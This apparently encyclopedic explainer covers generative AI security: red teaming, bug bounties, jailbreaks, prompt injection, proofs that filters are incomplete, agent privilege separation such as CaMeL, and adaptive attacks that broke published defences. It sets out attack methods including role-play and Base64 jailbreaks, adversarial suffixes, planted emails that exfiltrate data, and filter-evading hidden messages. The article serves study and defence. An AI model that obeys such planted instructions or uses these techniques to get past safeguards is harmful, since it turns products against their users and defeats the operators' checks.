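# Security of generative AI products, with adversarial testing before launch and bug bounties for AI systems

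## How generative AI products are built, attacked and tested

Generative AI products, such as chatbots, coding tools and email assistants, use a trained model to produce text, images, code or speech on request. Their makers limit what they will do, but people can get round these limits, extract data or turn a product against its own users, often using only ordinary sentences. Companies look for such failures before launch by attacking their own products or inviting others to, a practice known as red teaming. After launch, many also run bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws.

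Both practices come from conventional computer security. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen, 2025) describes a red team there as simulating an adversary's attack so that defenders can find better strategies. AI companies adopted both practices early. OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). Soon after ChatGPT appeared later that year, users were trading tricks for getting past its restrictions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) then showed that people who aren't using a product can attack it too.

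### One request, layer by layer

A model turns an input into an output, but customers use a system, which Ahmad and colleagues define as one or more models combined with data inputs, hardware, software and interfaces. An email assistant, for example, has most of the layers that matter for security. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues built a simulated one as the target of a public hacking contest, described in *LLMail-Inject* (2025).

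Suppose a user asks an email assistant what colleagues have written about a project. The software places the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions on the assistant's job and manner, ahead of the user's request in the model's input. A retriever then searches the mailbox and adds the text of the ten most relevant emails to the same input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and it lets a model answer from documents that were never in its training data.

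Before the assistant releases its answer, its defences check for signs of an attack. One is a classifier, a smaller program that labels text as suspicious or harmless. Another is a second language model instructed to flag planted commands. A third compares the main model's internal activity before and after it processes the emails, to detect whether the task has drifted from the user's request. A further measure, called spotlighting, marks the emails as data and tells the model not to follow instructions inside them. Commercial products often screen the model's output as well as its input.

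The model then writes either an answer for the user or a structured request to use a tool. In the simulated assistant, the tool sends email, and the request must include a destination and some content. Ordinary software reads the request and carries it out. A model connected to tools like this is an agent, and in many agents the result of each action returns to the model as input for the next step.

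The model's input combines text from the developer, the user and everyone who has sent the user a relevant email. The US standards agency NIST (2025) attributes many attacks to language models having no separate channels for data and instructions. It also notes that different organisations often train the model, host it and build the application. A weakness in one model can therefore pass into many products, and each product can add its own, for instance by giving the model access to a private mailbox.

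### Who attacks whom

The simplest attack is a jailbreak, an input with which a user gets a model to produce something its developer has trained or set it to refuse. For example, a user might ask the email assistant for instructions for making a weapon and reword the request until the model complies. The user might set up a role-play, or put the request into a cipher that the model can decode but that its safety training did not cover.

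Most jailbreaks depend on the wording of one question. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across many forbidden requests, and developers fear it more because its finder can reuse it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pays for universal jailbreaks through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* and checks them against harmful biological questions that it shares only with accepted participants. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) used a similar test, which required a single prompt to get answers to all five biological questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation.

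Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and the target is the application. An employee might type text into the company's email assistant that overrides the system prompt and makes the assistant reveal it, or that makes the assistant misuse a tool to run commands on the company's database. Either attack harms the business that operates the assistant.

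Sources define "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" differently. NIST treats a jailbreak as one kind of direct prompting attack. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined "prompt injection", keeps the two separate and has complained that people confuse the terms (Willison, 2024). By his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model, while prompt injection attacks an application that joins a developer's trusted text to untrusted text from someone else. Of these two attacks, only jailbreaking, by his definitions, can work on a model with no application around it.

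In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no account with the product and never talks to it. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties, which are a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The attacker controls some of the source's content. With the email assistant, the attacker sends the user an email that may look like routine business correspondence but contains a request meant for the assistant, such as to send a message to an outside address. When the user later asks for a summary of recent mail, the assistant also sends the message.

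In the contest that Abdelnabi and colleagues ran, an attack succeeded only if the retriever selected the malicious email, the defences failed to flag it, and the model called the email tool with exactly the right arguments. The easier levels guaranteed the first condition because the user always asked for a summary of the latest two or ten emails, which included the attacker's. On the hardest level, the assistant also had to find a profit forecast in a different email and send it out.

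Attackers can also plant instructions outside email. Greshake and colleagues listed web pages with text invisible to human readers, code in public repositories, and passages that a user copies from an attacker's site and pastes into a chatbot. They also described a worm, an email that makes the recipient's assistant send the same instructions to other people.

Indirect injections and jailbreaks differ more clearly in whom they harm than in technique, since an injected email can itself contain a jailbreak. People who write jailbreaks receive output they wanted. If anyone else is harmed, it is usually because the user acts on the answer, and many jailbreaks yield only rude language or facts that a search engine would find. The victim of an indirect injection has asked for nothing improper and may never see the text that caused the damage. NIST observes that in many cases this victim is the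 product's primary user. The public bounty programme that OpenAI (2026) opened in March follows this division, accepting reports of attacker text that hijacks a victim's agent and leaving jailbreaks to separate private campaigns. Those campaigns concentrate on biology because a jailbreak that gave real help with a biological weapon could do far more damage than a leaked email.

### Five ways of looking for flaws

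Developers can look for these failures themselves, hire outside testers, or invite the public to look. The usual arrangements differ in who tests, when, with what access and for what reward.

| Form | Who tests | When | Access | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red teaming | The developer's own staff | From early development onwards | The widest, including versions without safeguards | Salary |
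| Contracted external red teaming | Invited experts, academic groups, specialist firms | Mostly before launch | Versions and interfaces chosen by the developer | Agreed fee |
| Prize contest | Anyone who registers or qualifies | A fixed period, before or after launch | A simulated product or a chosen model | Prizes for rank or first success |
| Vulnerability disclosure programme | Anyone | After launch | The public product | None |
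| Bug bounty | Anyone, or accepted applicants | After launch, usually with no end date | The public product, sometimes with free use | A reward for each valid report |

Internal teams know the product and can start testing before there is much to show outsiders. Ahmad and colleagues also recommend internal teams where legal or intellectual-property concerns prevent the use of external testers. External testers bring knowledge that a developer may lack, such as knowledge of medicine or a region's politics, and their independence makes the results easier to trust.

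The version testers receive affects what they can find. Testing a model without safeguards shows its raw capabilities, but gives little indication of how safe the eventual product will be. A version close to release lets testers attack the safeguards, though it may still lack the monitoring and enforcement that the company applies to live accounts. Only the launched product has all of these protections, and by then users are already exposed to any remaining flaws. This is the main reason for combining tests before launch with bounties after it.

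Contest organisers can set the conditions more freely. Abdelnabi and colleagues told their 839 participants how each defence worked and set no limit on failed attempts, but withheld the system prompt and the exact name of the email tool. They wanted adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, because a determined criminal would also read the published research.

In practice the categories overlap. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) reproduces a scheme by the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, that treats a bounty programme as a set of separate choices about compensation, disclosure, duration, scope (the systems and kinds of flaw for which it accepts reports) and access. By those measures, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 programme was called a bounty but was closer to a contest, because it had a closing date and its main award went to the first complete success.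 Anthropic's programme is ongoing and gives participants free use of a model for testing, but it requires them to apply and to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports a criticism that many red-teaming exercises concentrate on the model and neglect the system around it. Testing only the email assistant's model would not show whether a stranger can get a message past the retriever, or what the email tool can send.

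### The path of a conventional bounty report

Bug bounties for AI use a procedure taken from ordinary software. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, divides the work into six stages: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment of the fix. A flaw at GitLab, a company whose software stores and manages other companies' code, went through all six.

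A researcher using the name asterion04 found that GitLab's software could send a password-reset email to an address the account's owner had never verified, so an attacker could take over an account without the owner doing anything. According to Nagaraj, in *$35,000 Bounty*, the researcher reported this on 20 December 2023 through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for others.

The next step is triage, the sorting of reports into valid, invalid, duplicate and urgent. In GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, HackerOne's staff check each report first and pass valid ones to GitLab. A GitLab engineer then looks for earlier reports of the same flaw, confirms that the flaw is in scope and, if necessary, reproduces it in a test account. Engineers write their own attack code for this in case the reporter's code is malicious.

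The engineer also rates the severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which converts the answers to a fixed set of questions into a score from 0 to 10. The password flaw scored 10.0 because it had the worst answer to every question. An attacker could exploit it over a network, with little difficulty, with no existing privileges and without any action by the victim. The damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component, and the possible harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability was high.

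GitLab uses the score to help set the payment. It pays part of the reward at triage for flaws of medium severity or above, and after 30 days it may pay an approved award even if engineers have not yet confirmed a fix. The researcher received $35,000 for this report.

GitLab released the fix on 11 January 2024, 22 days after the report. CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in GitLab* (2024) gives the same date for the company's advisory. In its announcement, GitLab thanked asterion04 and gave the flaw's public catalogue number, CVE-2023-7028. GitLab's procedure is to wait 90 days after a patch before publishing the full report, but this one became public on 26 February 2025, more than a year after the fix.

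Many customers run GitLab on their own servers, and a patch protects them only once they install it. The CVE Program's *CVE-2023-7028* records that on 1 May 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited.

People can disagree about the severity of even a conventional flaw. In April 2025 a researcher called Brutecat showed Google that an attacker could find the phone number behind a Google account by rapid guessing. Once the attacker knew the account's display name, finding a US number took about 20 minutes and a Dutch one 15 seconds. Boing Boing's *google bug let strangers find your phone number* (2025) reports that Google first awarded $1,337 because it thought exploitation was unlikely, then raised the total to $5,000 after an appeal. By then Google had re-rated the flaw from low to medium, according to ThaiCERT's *Google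 Patches Critical Vulnerability That Risked Exposure of Users’ Phone Numbers*, and on 6 June it confirmed that it had shut down the vulnerable page.

Flaws in AI products make three of these steps harder, starting with reproduction. GitLab's engineers could repeat the password reset and expect the same result, but a model may respond differently to the same text. OpenAI therefore asks that a reported hijacking of an agent work at least half the time. Reports also tend to omit details that engineers need to reproduce the flaw. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, and how and from where the reporter accessed it, but most of the forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.

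The severity of a jailbreak is hard to score with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which covers access to computers and data but not how dangerous a model's answer is. Anthropic instead grades jailbreaks on an internal rubric, according to how detailed and accurate the harmful responses are.

Fixing a flaw may be the most awkward step. GitLab could correct the code that handled password resets and tell customers which version to install. But Sinha and colleagues argue that AI systems often contain "unpatchable bugs", and that this changes which flaws a company should disclose and how it should contain them.

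## Arguments and proofs about why language models are exploitable

The main weaknesses of language models come from how the models process text and how developers train them, rather than from coding mistakes like GitLab's, so these weaknesses remain even when everything works as designed.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives text from the developer, the user and third parties as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, because whoever wrote the text can change what the product does next.

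Programmers met a similar problem in databases decades ago. A carelessly written website builds a command in SQL, the language of many databases, by pasting a visitor's text into it. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL into the surname box can make the database run it. The solution is a parameterised query, in which the website sends the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank, so the database never interprets that text as a command.

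In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. A database handles commands and values differently, so programmers can enforce a boundary between them. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no such boundary. In one of his examples, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in theirs telling the model to approve the application. The recruiter's tool has no way to make the model read the CV only as a CV.

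Developers try to create the boundary in other ways, such as the email assistant's spotlighting and detectors, or training models to prioritize the developer's instructions over anything in the data. David C accepts that these measures can make attacks harder, but says they impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it. He is most wary of blocking known phrases, since attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways.

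He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can fix a conventional confused deputy, but he argues that with a language model, designers should assume the trick will sometimes work and should limit the damage.

This argument does not quantify the risk, and a model might learn to ignore nearly all planted instructions. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) considers even blocking 99% of attacks a failing grade in security, because an attacker's job is to find the remaining 1%.

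### Why safety training leaves gaps

Jailbreaks need a further explanation, because developers train models to refuse certain requests no matter who makes them. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), the best-known account, traces them to two features of training.

One reason language models are exploitable is that their training objectives can conflict. A model learns to continue text from a large collection, then to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can use one objective to undermine another. Some jailbreaks tell the model to begin its answer by cheerfully agreeing. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely comes after such an opening. Other jailbreaks forbid the words that refusals usually contain.

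Wei and colleagues checked that these details mattered. When they replaced the agreeable opening with a plain greeting, the attack's success rate on 32 harmful requests to GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. Reversing the rules about banned words cut the second attack's success rate from 25% to zero.

The other feature is mismatched generalisation, where a model's abilities extend further than its safety training. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and symbols. Its safety training probably included few requests in that form, and it answered some encoded requests that it refused in plain English. The attack did not work on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo because it mostly failed to understand the encoded requests.

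Wei and colleagues conclude that making models larger will not solve either problem. New abilities create new ways to attack a model unless safety training expands to cover them. The objectives conflict at any size because the training method penalises a model for moving away from its original behaviour even while teaching it to refuse. The researchers also argue that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model, since a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a harmful request written in it.

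The evidence for this account is indirect, because Wei and colleagues could not inspect the companies' models or training data. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called it a prominent hypothesis and said the causes were not sufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually.

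### What the proofs establish

Some researchers have tried to prove that certain defences can never be complete. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, start by treating a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P is the probability the model gives to any text, P₋ is an ill-behaved source and P₊ a well-behaved one. The weight α is the share of the ill-behaved source before anyone types a prompt, and safety training makes it small. But a prompt changes the weights. Each sentence typical of P₋ makes it more likely that the text comes from P₋, multiplying the odds by roughly e^β, where β measures how easily one can tell the sources apart. With enough such sentences, the model behaves almost entirely like P₋. The number needed is at most:

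(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The term ε is how far the model's average behaviour, scored from −1 to +1, may fall short of the bad behaviour the attacker wants.

Wolf and colleagues' experiments with Llama models suggested values of 18 to 30 for log(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. If the values are 18 and 5, and ε is 0.1, the ill-behaved source starts with a weight of about one in 66 million, and five sentences are enough to bring it out. Making that weight a million times smaller would add only about three sentences. Other defences also lengthen the attack without preventing it. If the developer adds a system prompt that encourages good behaviour, the attack must grow roughly in proportion to that prompt's length. Generating n answers and choosing the best-behaved one adds only (log n)/β sentences to the attack.

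Besides a small chance of a bad answer, the theorem requires the ill-behaved source to stay bad whatever the prompt and to remain distinguishable from the rest of the model. Nobody can extract such a source from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. Text from this copy made the ordinary chat version misbehave after about three sentences, close to the theory's prediction. However, they tested traits such as disagreeableness, which may work differently from knowledge of how to make a weapon. The theorem does not apply if training removes a behaviour completely, and it does not cover a separate filter that blocks the prompt. A strict limit on prompt length could also protect a model whose α is small enough.

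Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, examine filters that judge text by its meaning, which they call semantic censorship. Their first argument uses Rice's theorem, the result in the theory of computation that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. So no filter can recognise every malicious program that a model might write. They acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but cite the long struggle to detect viruses as evidence that the problem is also hard in practice.

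The second argument applies to text of limited length. It assumes that a model can carry out any reversible transformation a user describes, such as encryption, and that a forbidden text remains forbidden in disguise if the recipient can reverse the disguise. Suppose a filter permits some texts and forbids others. Any permitted text could then be a disguised forbidden text that the user knows how to recover. The filter must therefore forbid every permitted text as well, unless it allows everything.

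This proves that a filter cannot judge an output with certainty from the output alone, though an imperfect filter may still be useful. The proof also assumes that models transform text correctly. In practice they make mistakes, but giving them tools to run code makes the assumption more realistic. The proof does not cover filters that read the user's input, which might treat a request to encrypt the answer as suspicious.

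Glukhov and colleagues also describe an attack that works without disguised text. A user asks in separate conversations for harmless pieces of code, then combines them into ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. The user has to know how to combine the pieces, but each answer is acceptable by itself, so even a filter that judged single answers perfectly would allow them all. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary security measures, such as controlling access and monitoring what users do over time.

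A later result concerns speed. Companies want filters that are cheaper to run than the models they protect, and Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show how a prompt could exploit the difference. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve:

1. The attacker multiplies two large prime numbers to get n. The puzzle is to square a starting number t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, while everyone else must do the squarings one after another.
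2. The attacker uses the solution to encrypt a harmful request.
3. A text generator normally makes random choices as it writes. The attacker replaces these with the puzzle and the encrypted request, which look random, so the resulting message reads like any innocent one.
4. The model recovers the hidden material from the message, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

A filter without time for the squarings cannot tell this message from a harmless one. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure and that the filter is much faster than the model. It also uses a model built to look for hidden messages, and Ball and colleagues admit that this behaviour is contrived. The result therefore rules out a method of building fast prompt filters that works for every possible model, but does not show that the filters on any current product must fail. Ball and colleagues reply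 that contrived weaknesses have become real before, as in a 2016 theft of more than $60 million on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

A similar proof covers filters that check a model's output, even filters that run for longer than the model. It again depends on a specially constructed model, and on a kind of harm that no efficient filter can recognise. Neither proof covers safeguards that use the model's internal workings, such as the email assistant's check for changes in internal activity.

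### The arithmetic of repeated tries

The proofs do not tell a company how soon an attacker will get through. The simplest estimate supposes that each try succeeds with probability p and that the tries are independent. All k tries then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries and over 99% in 500. If a defence ten times better cuts the chance per try to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,000 tries to reach 63%. That may be a small obstacle for an attacker who automates the attempts.

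Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and their later attempts may be better. Defenders can learn from those failures too. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an injection, and advises companies to watch for failed tool calls, which could reveal the attack before it works.

Similar attempts also tend to fail together. In tests by Wei and colleagues, Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, so 100 rewordings of one role play would probably have achieved very little. An average success rate can hide this. Suppose an attack always works on 1% of requests and never on the others. Its average success rate is 1%, but someone who tries it 100 times on one randomly chosen request still has only a 1% chance of success.

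Repeating a successful attack helps show whether it exploited a weak point or succeeded by luck. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) attacked a defended coding agent on 232 tasks and succeeded on 11, or 4.7%. They then repeated each successful attack five times, and all 55 repeats failed. If every run had a 4.7% chance of success, all 55 would fail about 7% of the time, so the original successes look more like luck than weak points in those 11 tasks. Such an attack would fall well short of OpenAI's rule that a reported hijacking must work at least half the time, but an attacker who can keep trying could still use it.

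### Why fixes are partial and attacks spread

Developers usually respond to a jailbreak by training the model on examples of it or adding a filter, because there is no single faulty line of code to correct. These fixes can have limited effect. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and the model resisted even the role-play attacks that worked on GPT-4. But it also refused a harmless request presented in the same way, and for each of the 32 harmful requests tested, at least one other attack method still worked. Attackers can also combine simple techniques, and the number of combinations grows much faster than developers can collect examples.

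One attack can work on several companies' models because the companies train them in similar ways. The strongest combination of attacks that Wei and colleagues tested worked on 94% of requests to GPT-4 and 81% of requests to Claude v1.3. But a popular role-play prompt worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 and none to Claude, so a company's own training can block an attack that works on another company's model.

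Attacks on images tend to transfer less well to other models when they depend on tiny changes tuned to one model. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tried to use this to defend agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. They had a second model check the first model's reading of each page. An altered advertisement still got past the check by causing the first model to give an answer that looked correct to the second.

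### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

The best reply to this pessimism is to accept that an attacker may control a model's output, and to limit what that output can do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. David C passes on a simpler rule from an online discussion, that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges, so an assistant reading a stranger's email could do only what the stranger could.

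An agent can apply the principle by fixing its plan before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to the user's boss, the agent decides at the start to read the calendar and then email the boss. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a step or change the recipient, although it can still alter the body of the email.

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an agent's work between two models. A privileged model sees the user's request, makes the plan and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads documents but has no tools. The privileged model handles the quarantined model's results through labels, without reading them. This design can fail when a task requires the agent to take an address from untrusted text, a flaw that researchers at Google DeepMind found and Willison later described. If a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's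 address is in the meeting notes, an instruction planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then follows its original plan but sends the document to the attacker.

The same researchers designed CaMeL to close this gap. As Willison explains, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program, and ordinary software runs it one step at a time. The software attaches tags to each piece of data, which, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), record where the data came from and who may read it. Before the assistant sends the document, the software checks the tags against a security policy. Because the address came from the meeting notes, the software can block the email or ask the user to approve it, even if no model detects the attack.

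Separating privileges can help even without such tags. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a test with 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single, undefended agent. When one agent read the untrusted text and another held the tools, only 0.31% of them succeeded. Because the test reused those attacks, the result is weaker evidence of protection against attackers who adapt to the new design.

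CaMeL still has weaknesses. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that tags on data are not always enough, because a plan may choose its next step based on the quarantined model's answer, which lets an attacker who controls the answer control that choice. CaMeL has a stricter mode intended to prevent this. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports other weaknesses, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that features of Python, in which CaMeL's plans are written, make it difficult to give strong guarantees about information flow.

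Foerster and colleagues found a related problem when they adapted the design, without its security policies, to agents that operate a computer. They hid a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The agent's plan already included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the fake one and went to the attacker's site.

People can weaken the protection too. Someone has to write and maintain the security policies, and Willison worries that users who see too many approval requests will start agreeing to everything. These designs also do little about jailbreaks that ask for dangerous information, because the user is the attacker and the answer itself is harmful.

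The largest drawback is that the agent becomes less useful. Hu and colleagues compared agents on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as office work, travel and banking. An undefended agent completed 61.9% of the tasks and CaMeL completed 30.9%. Hu and colleagues had reduced CaMeL's number of retries to save computing time, but even its developers reported only about 35%. On a set of software repair tasks, an agent with strict separation completed none, because the part that could edit the code received no information from the bug reports.

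Operating a computer is also hard to plan in advance, because the planning model must prepare for screens it cannot see. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, the plans averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for AgentDojo. Their design kept 28% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance with one attempt at each task, and 57% when any success in five attempts counted. The design also used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

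Looser separation recovers much of what strict separation loses. In Hu and colleagues' own design, one agent reads everything and another acts. In the software tests, the two could exchange hints of at most 100 characters, and the system completed about as many repairs as an undefended agent at roughly twice the cost. The design relies on short injections rarely working against strong models, and it has no formal guarantee. This is the defended agent mentioned earlier, on which 11 of the 232 attacks succeeded.

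Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable security guarantees, so they recommend building agents for narrower jobs. In their simplest design, a customer-service agent chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results, so text injected into those results cannot affect it. But this agent could not summarise a user's email, because it would have to read the email.

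## Experiments that set attackers against defences

In a laboratory, researchers can choose the model, the attack and what counts as success, which lets them measure how well a defence works. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that a program could write jailbreaks. Their program added a suffix of 20 tokens to a harmful request and revised the suffix over 500 steps, keeping replacements that made the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. It chose which replacements to try using the model's gradients, which indicate how a change in the input would alter the output. Calculating gradients requires a copy of the model, so the researchers developed their suffixes on freely available models and then tried them on commercial ones.

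"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" tested adversarial suffixes, which are strings added to the end of a prompt to make a model comply, on 388 harmful requests. At least one suffix worked on 86.6% of the requests with GPT-3.5, 46.9% with GPT-4 and 2.1% with Claude 2. Without a suffix, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% and GPT-4 with 8%.

The method has since become much less effective. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapted it to indirect prompt injection and tested it on AgentDojo, the simulated tasks that Hu and colleagues also used. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 97 user tasks and 629 security tests, and its software checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted.

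Gradient-based injections designed to work across many tasks succeeded 24.1% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. A rival method, in which one language model writes injections and improves them using another model's scores, succeeded 45.2% of the time without access to the target's weights. Each run took 2.4 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 21.9 hours for the gradient method. Choosing the gradient method's text replacements at random worked about as well as using the gradients. Fewer than 2% of the gradient-based injections that had worked on Qwen succeeded when Hofer and colleagues tried them on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

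### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The simplest way to test a defence is to run a fixed set of known attacks against it, which researchers call static evaluation. This takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but the attacks were written to beat earlier models, and the defence's designers may have trained it on similar ones. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows how the defence works and can revise an attack after each failure.

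Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that only adaptive evaluation gives convincing evidence of security. They point to a decade of research on image classifiers, in which variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. In their view, researchers working on language models have forgotten this lesson.

Standard and adaptive attacks can lead to opposite conclusions. Nasr and colleagues tested an undefended GPT-5 Mini in 80 scenarios. AgentDojo's standard attack never worked, while their adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of the scenarios. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an attacking model reads the target's replies and changes its approach over several rounds. When they counted only the attacker's first message, its success rate was between 0 and 1%.

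### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, attacked 12 defences of four kinds:

- Three change the prompt. They include spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.
- Three train the model on examples of attacks.
- Four are filters.
- Two rely on a hidden check. One of these, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON concludes that the untrusted text caused it.

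The researchers used four families of attack, all of which repeat a cycle of proposing an attack, scoring the result, selecting the best attempts and updating the approach. Gradient attacks work like the 2023 suffixes. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for success. Search attacks keep a pool of promising injections and ask a language model for new variations, with up to 800 queries to the target. The fourth family uses human attackers, recruited through a contest. For each defence, the researchers picked the methods they thought most likely to work.

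The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12 defences, but the adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, the rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded every time against two other training-based defences, Circuit Breakers and StruQ.

The search results on AgentDojo also show how much each defence reduced usefulness. The table has no column for the fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini because that attack never succeeded, with or without a defence.

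| Defence | User tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Fixed attack succeeds (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search attack succeeds (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search attack succeeds (GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI filter | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard filter | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
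| PromptGuard filter | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor filter | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but it also nearly halved the share of tasks completed. Injections are hard to filter because many successful ones read like routine office notes, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block harmless text. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

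Against the MELON defence on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without details of how the defence worked. Once the researchers supplied those details, the search began writing instructions that applied only when the agent was not summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%.

The tests were severe because a scenario counted as broken if any of up to 800 attempts worked, and because the search could see each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not. The results for GPT-5 Mini were less bleak than the paper's overall verdict. Spotlighting appeared to reduce the attack success rate from 75% to 47%, although the researchers ran the search only once per scenario and its results varied a lot between runs.

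Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs, which set an agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Their results therefore apply to defences that try to recognise or resist an attack, and provide little evidence about those that limit what a hijacked agent can do.

### The human contest

More than 500 people entered the contest, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge set out a user's task and an attacker's goal, and participants wrote text for the agent to find while doing the task. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it ran. The organisers disguised the models' names and did not say whether a defence was present.

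A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens it used, so short attacks scored best. The shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200, which another participant could take by finding a shorter one. The seven highest scorers overall won $8,000, $3,500, $1,500, $600, $400, $350 and $250. (If all 40 challenges had paid out, the prizes would have come to $22,600, a little more than the stated total.)

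According to Nasr and colleagues, participants beat every challenge. They produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting, 178 against prompt sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

Most individual submissions failed, though. With MELON in place, between 1.1% and 2.4% of submissions against GPT-5 succeeded, depending on how much reasoning the model did. Some models did worse with a defence than without one. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with spotlighting and 28.8% without it. Spotlighting probably did not help the attackers. The contest did not control who attacked which version or how often they tried, so these percentages do not reliably measure how much a defence helps.

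### People against programs

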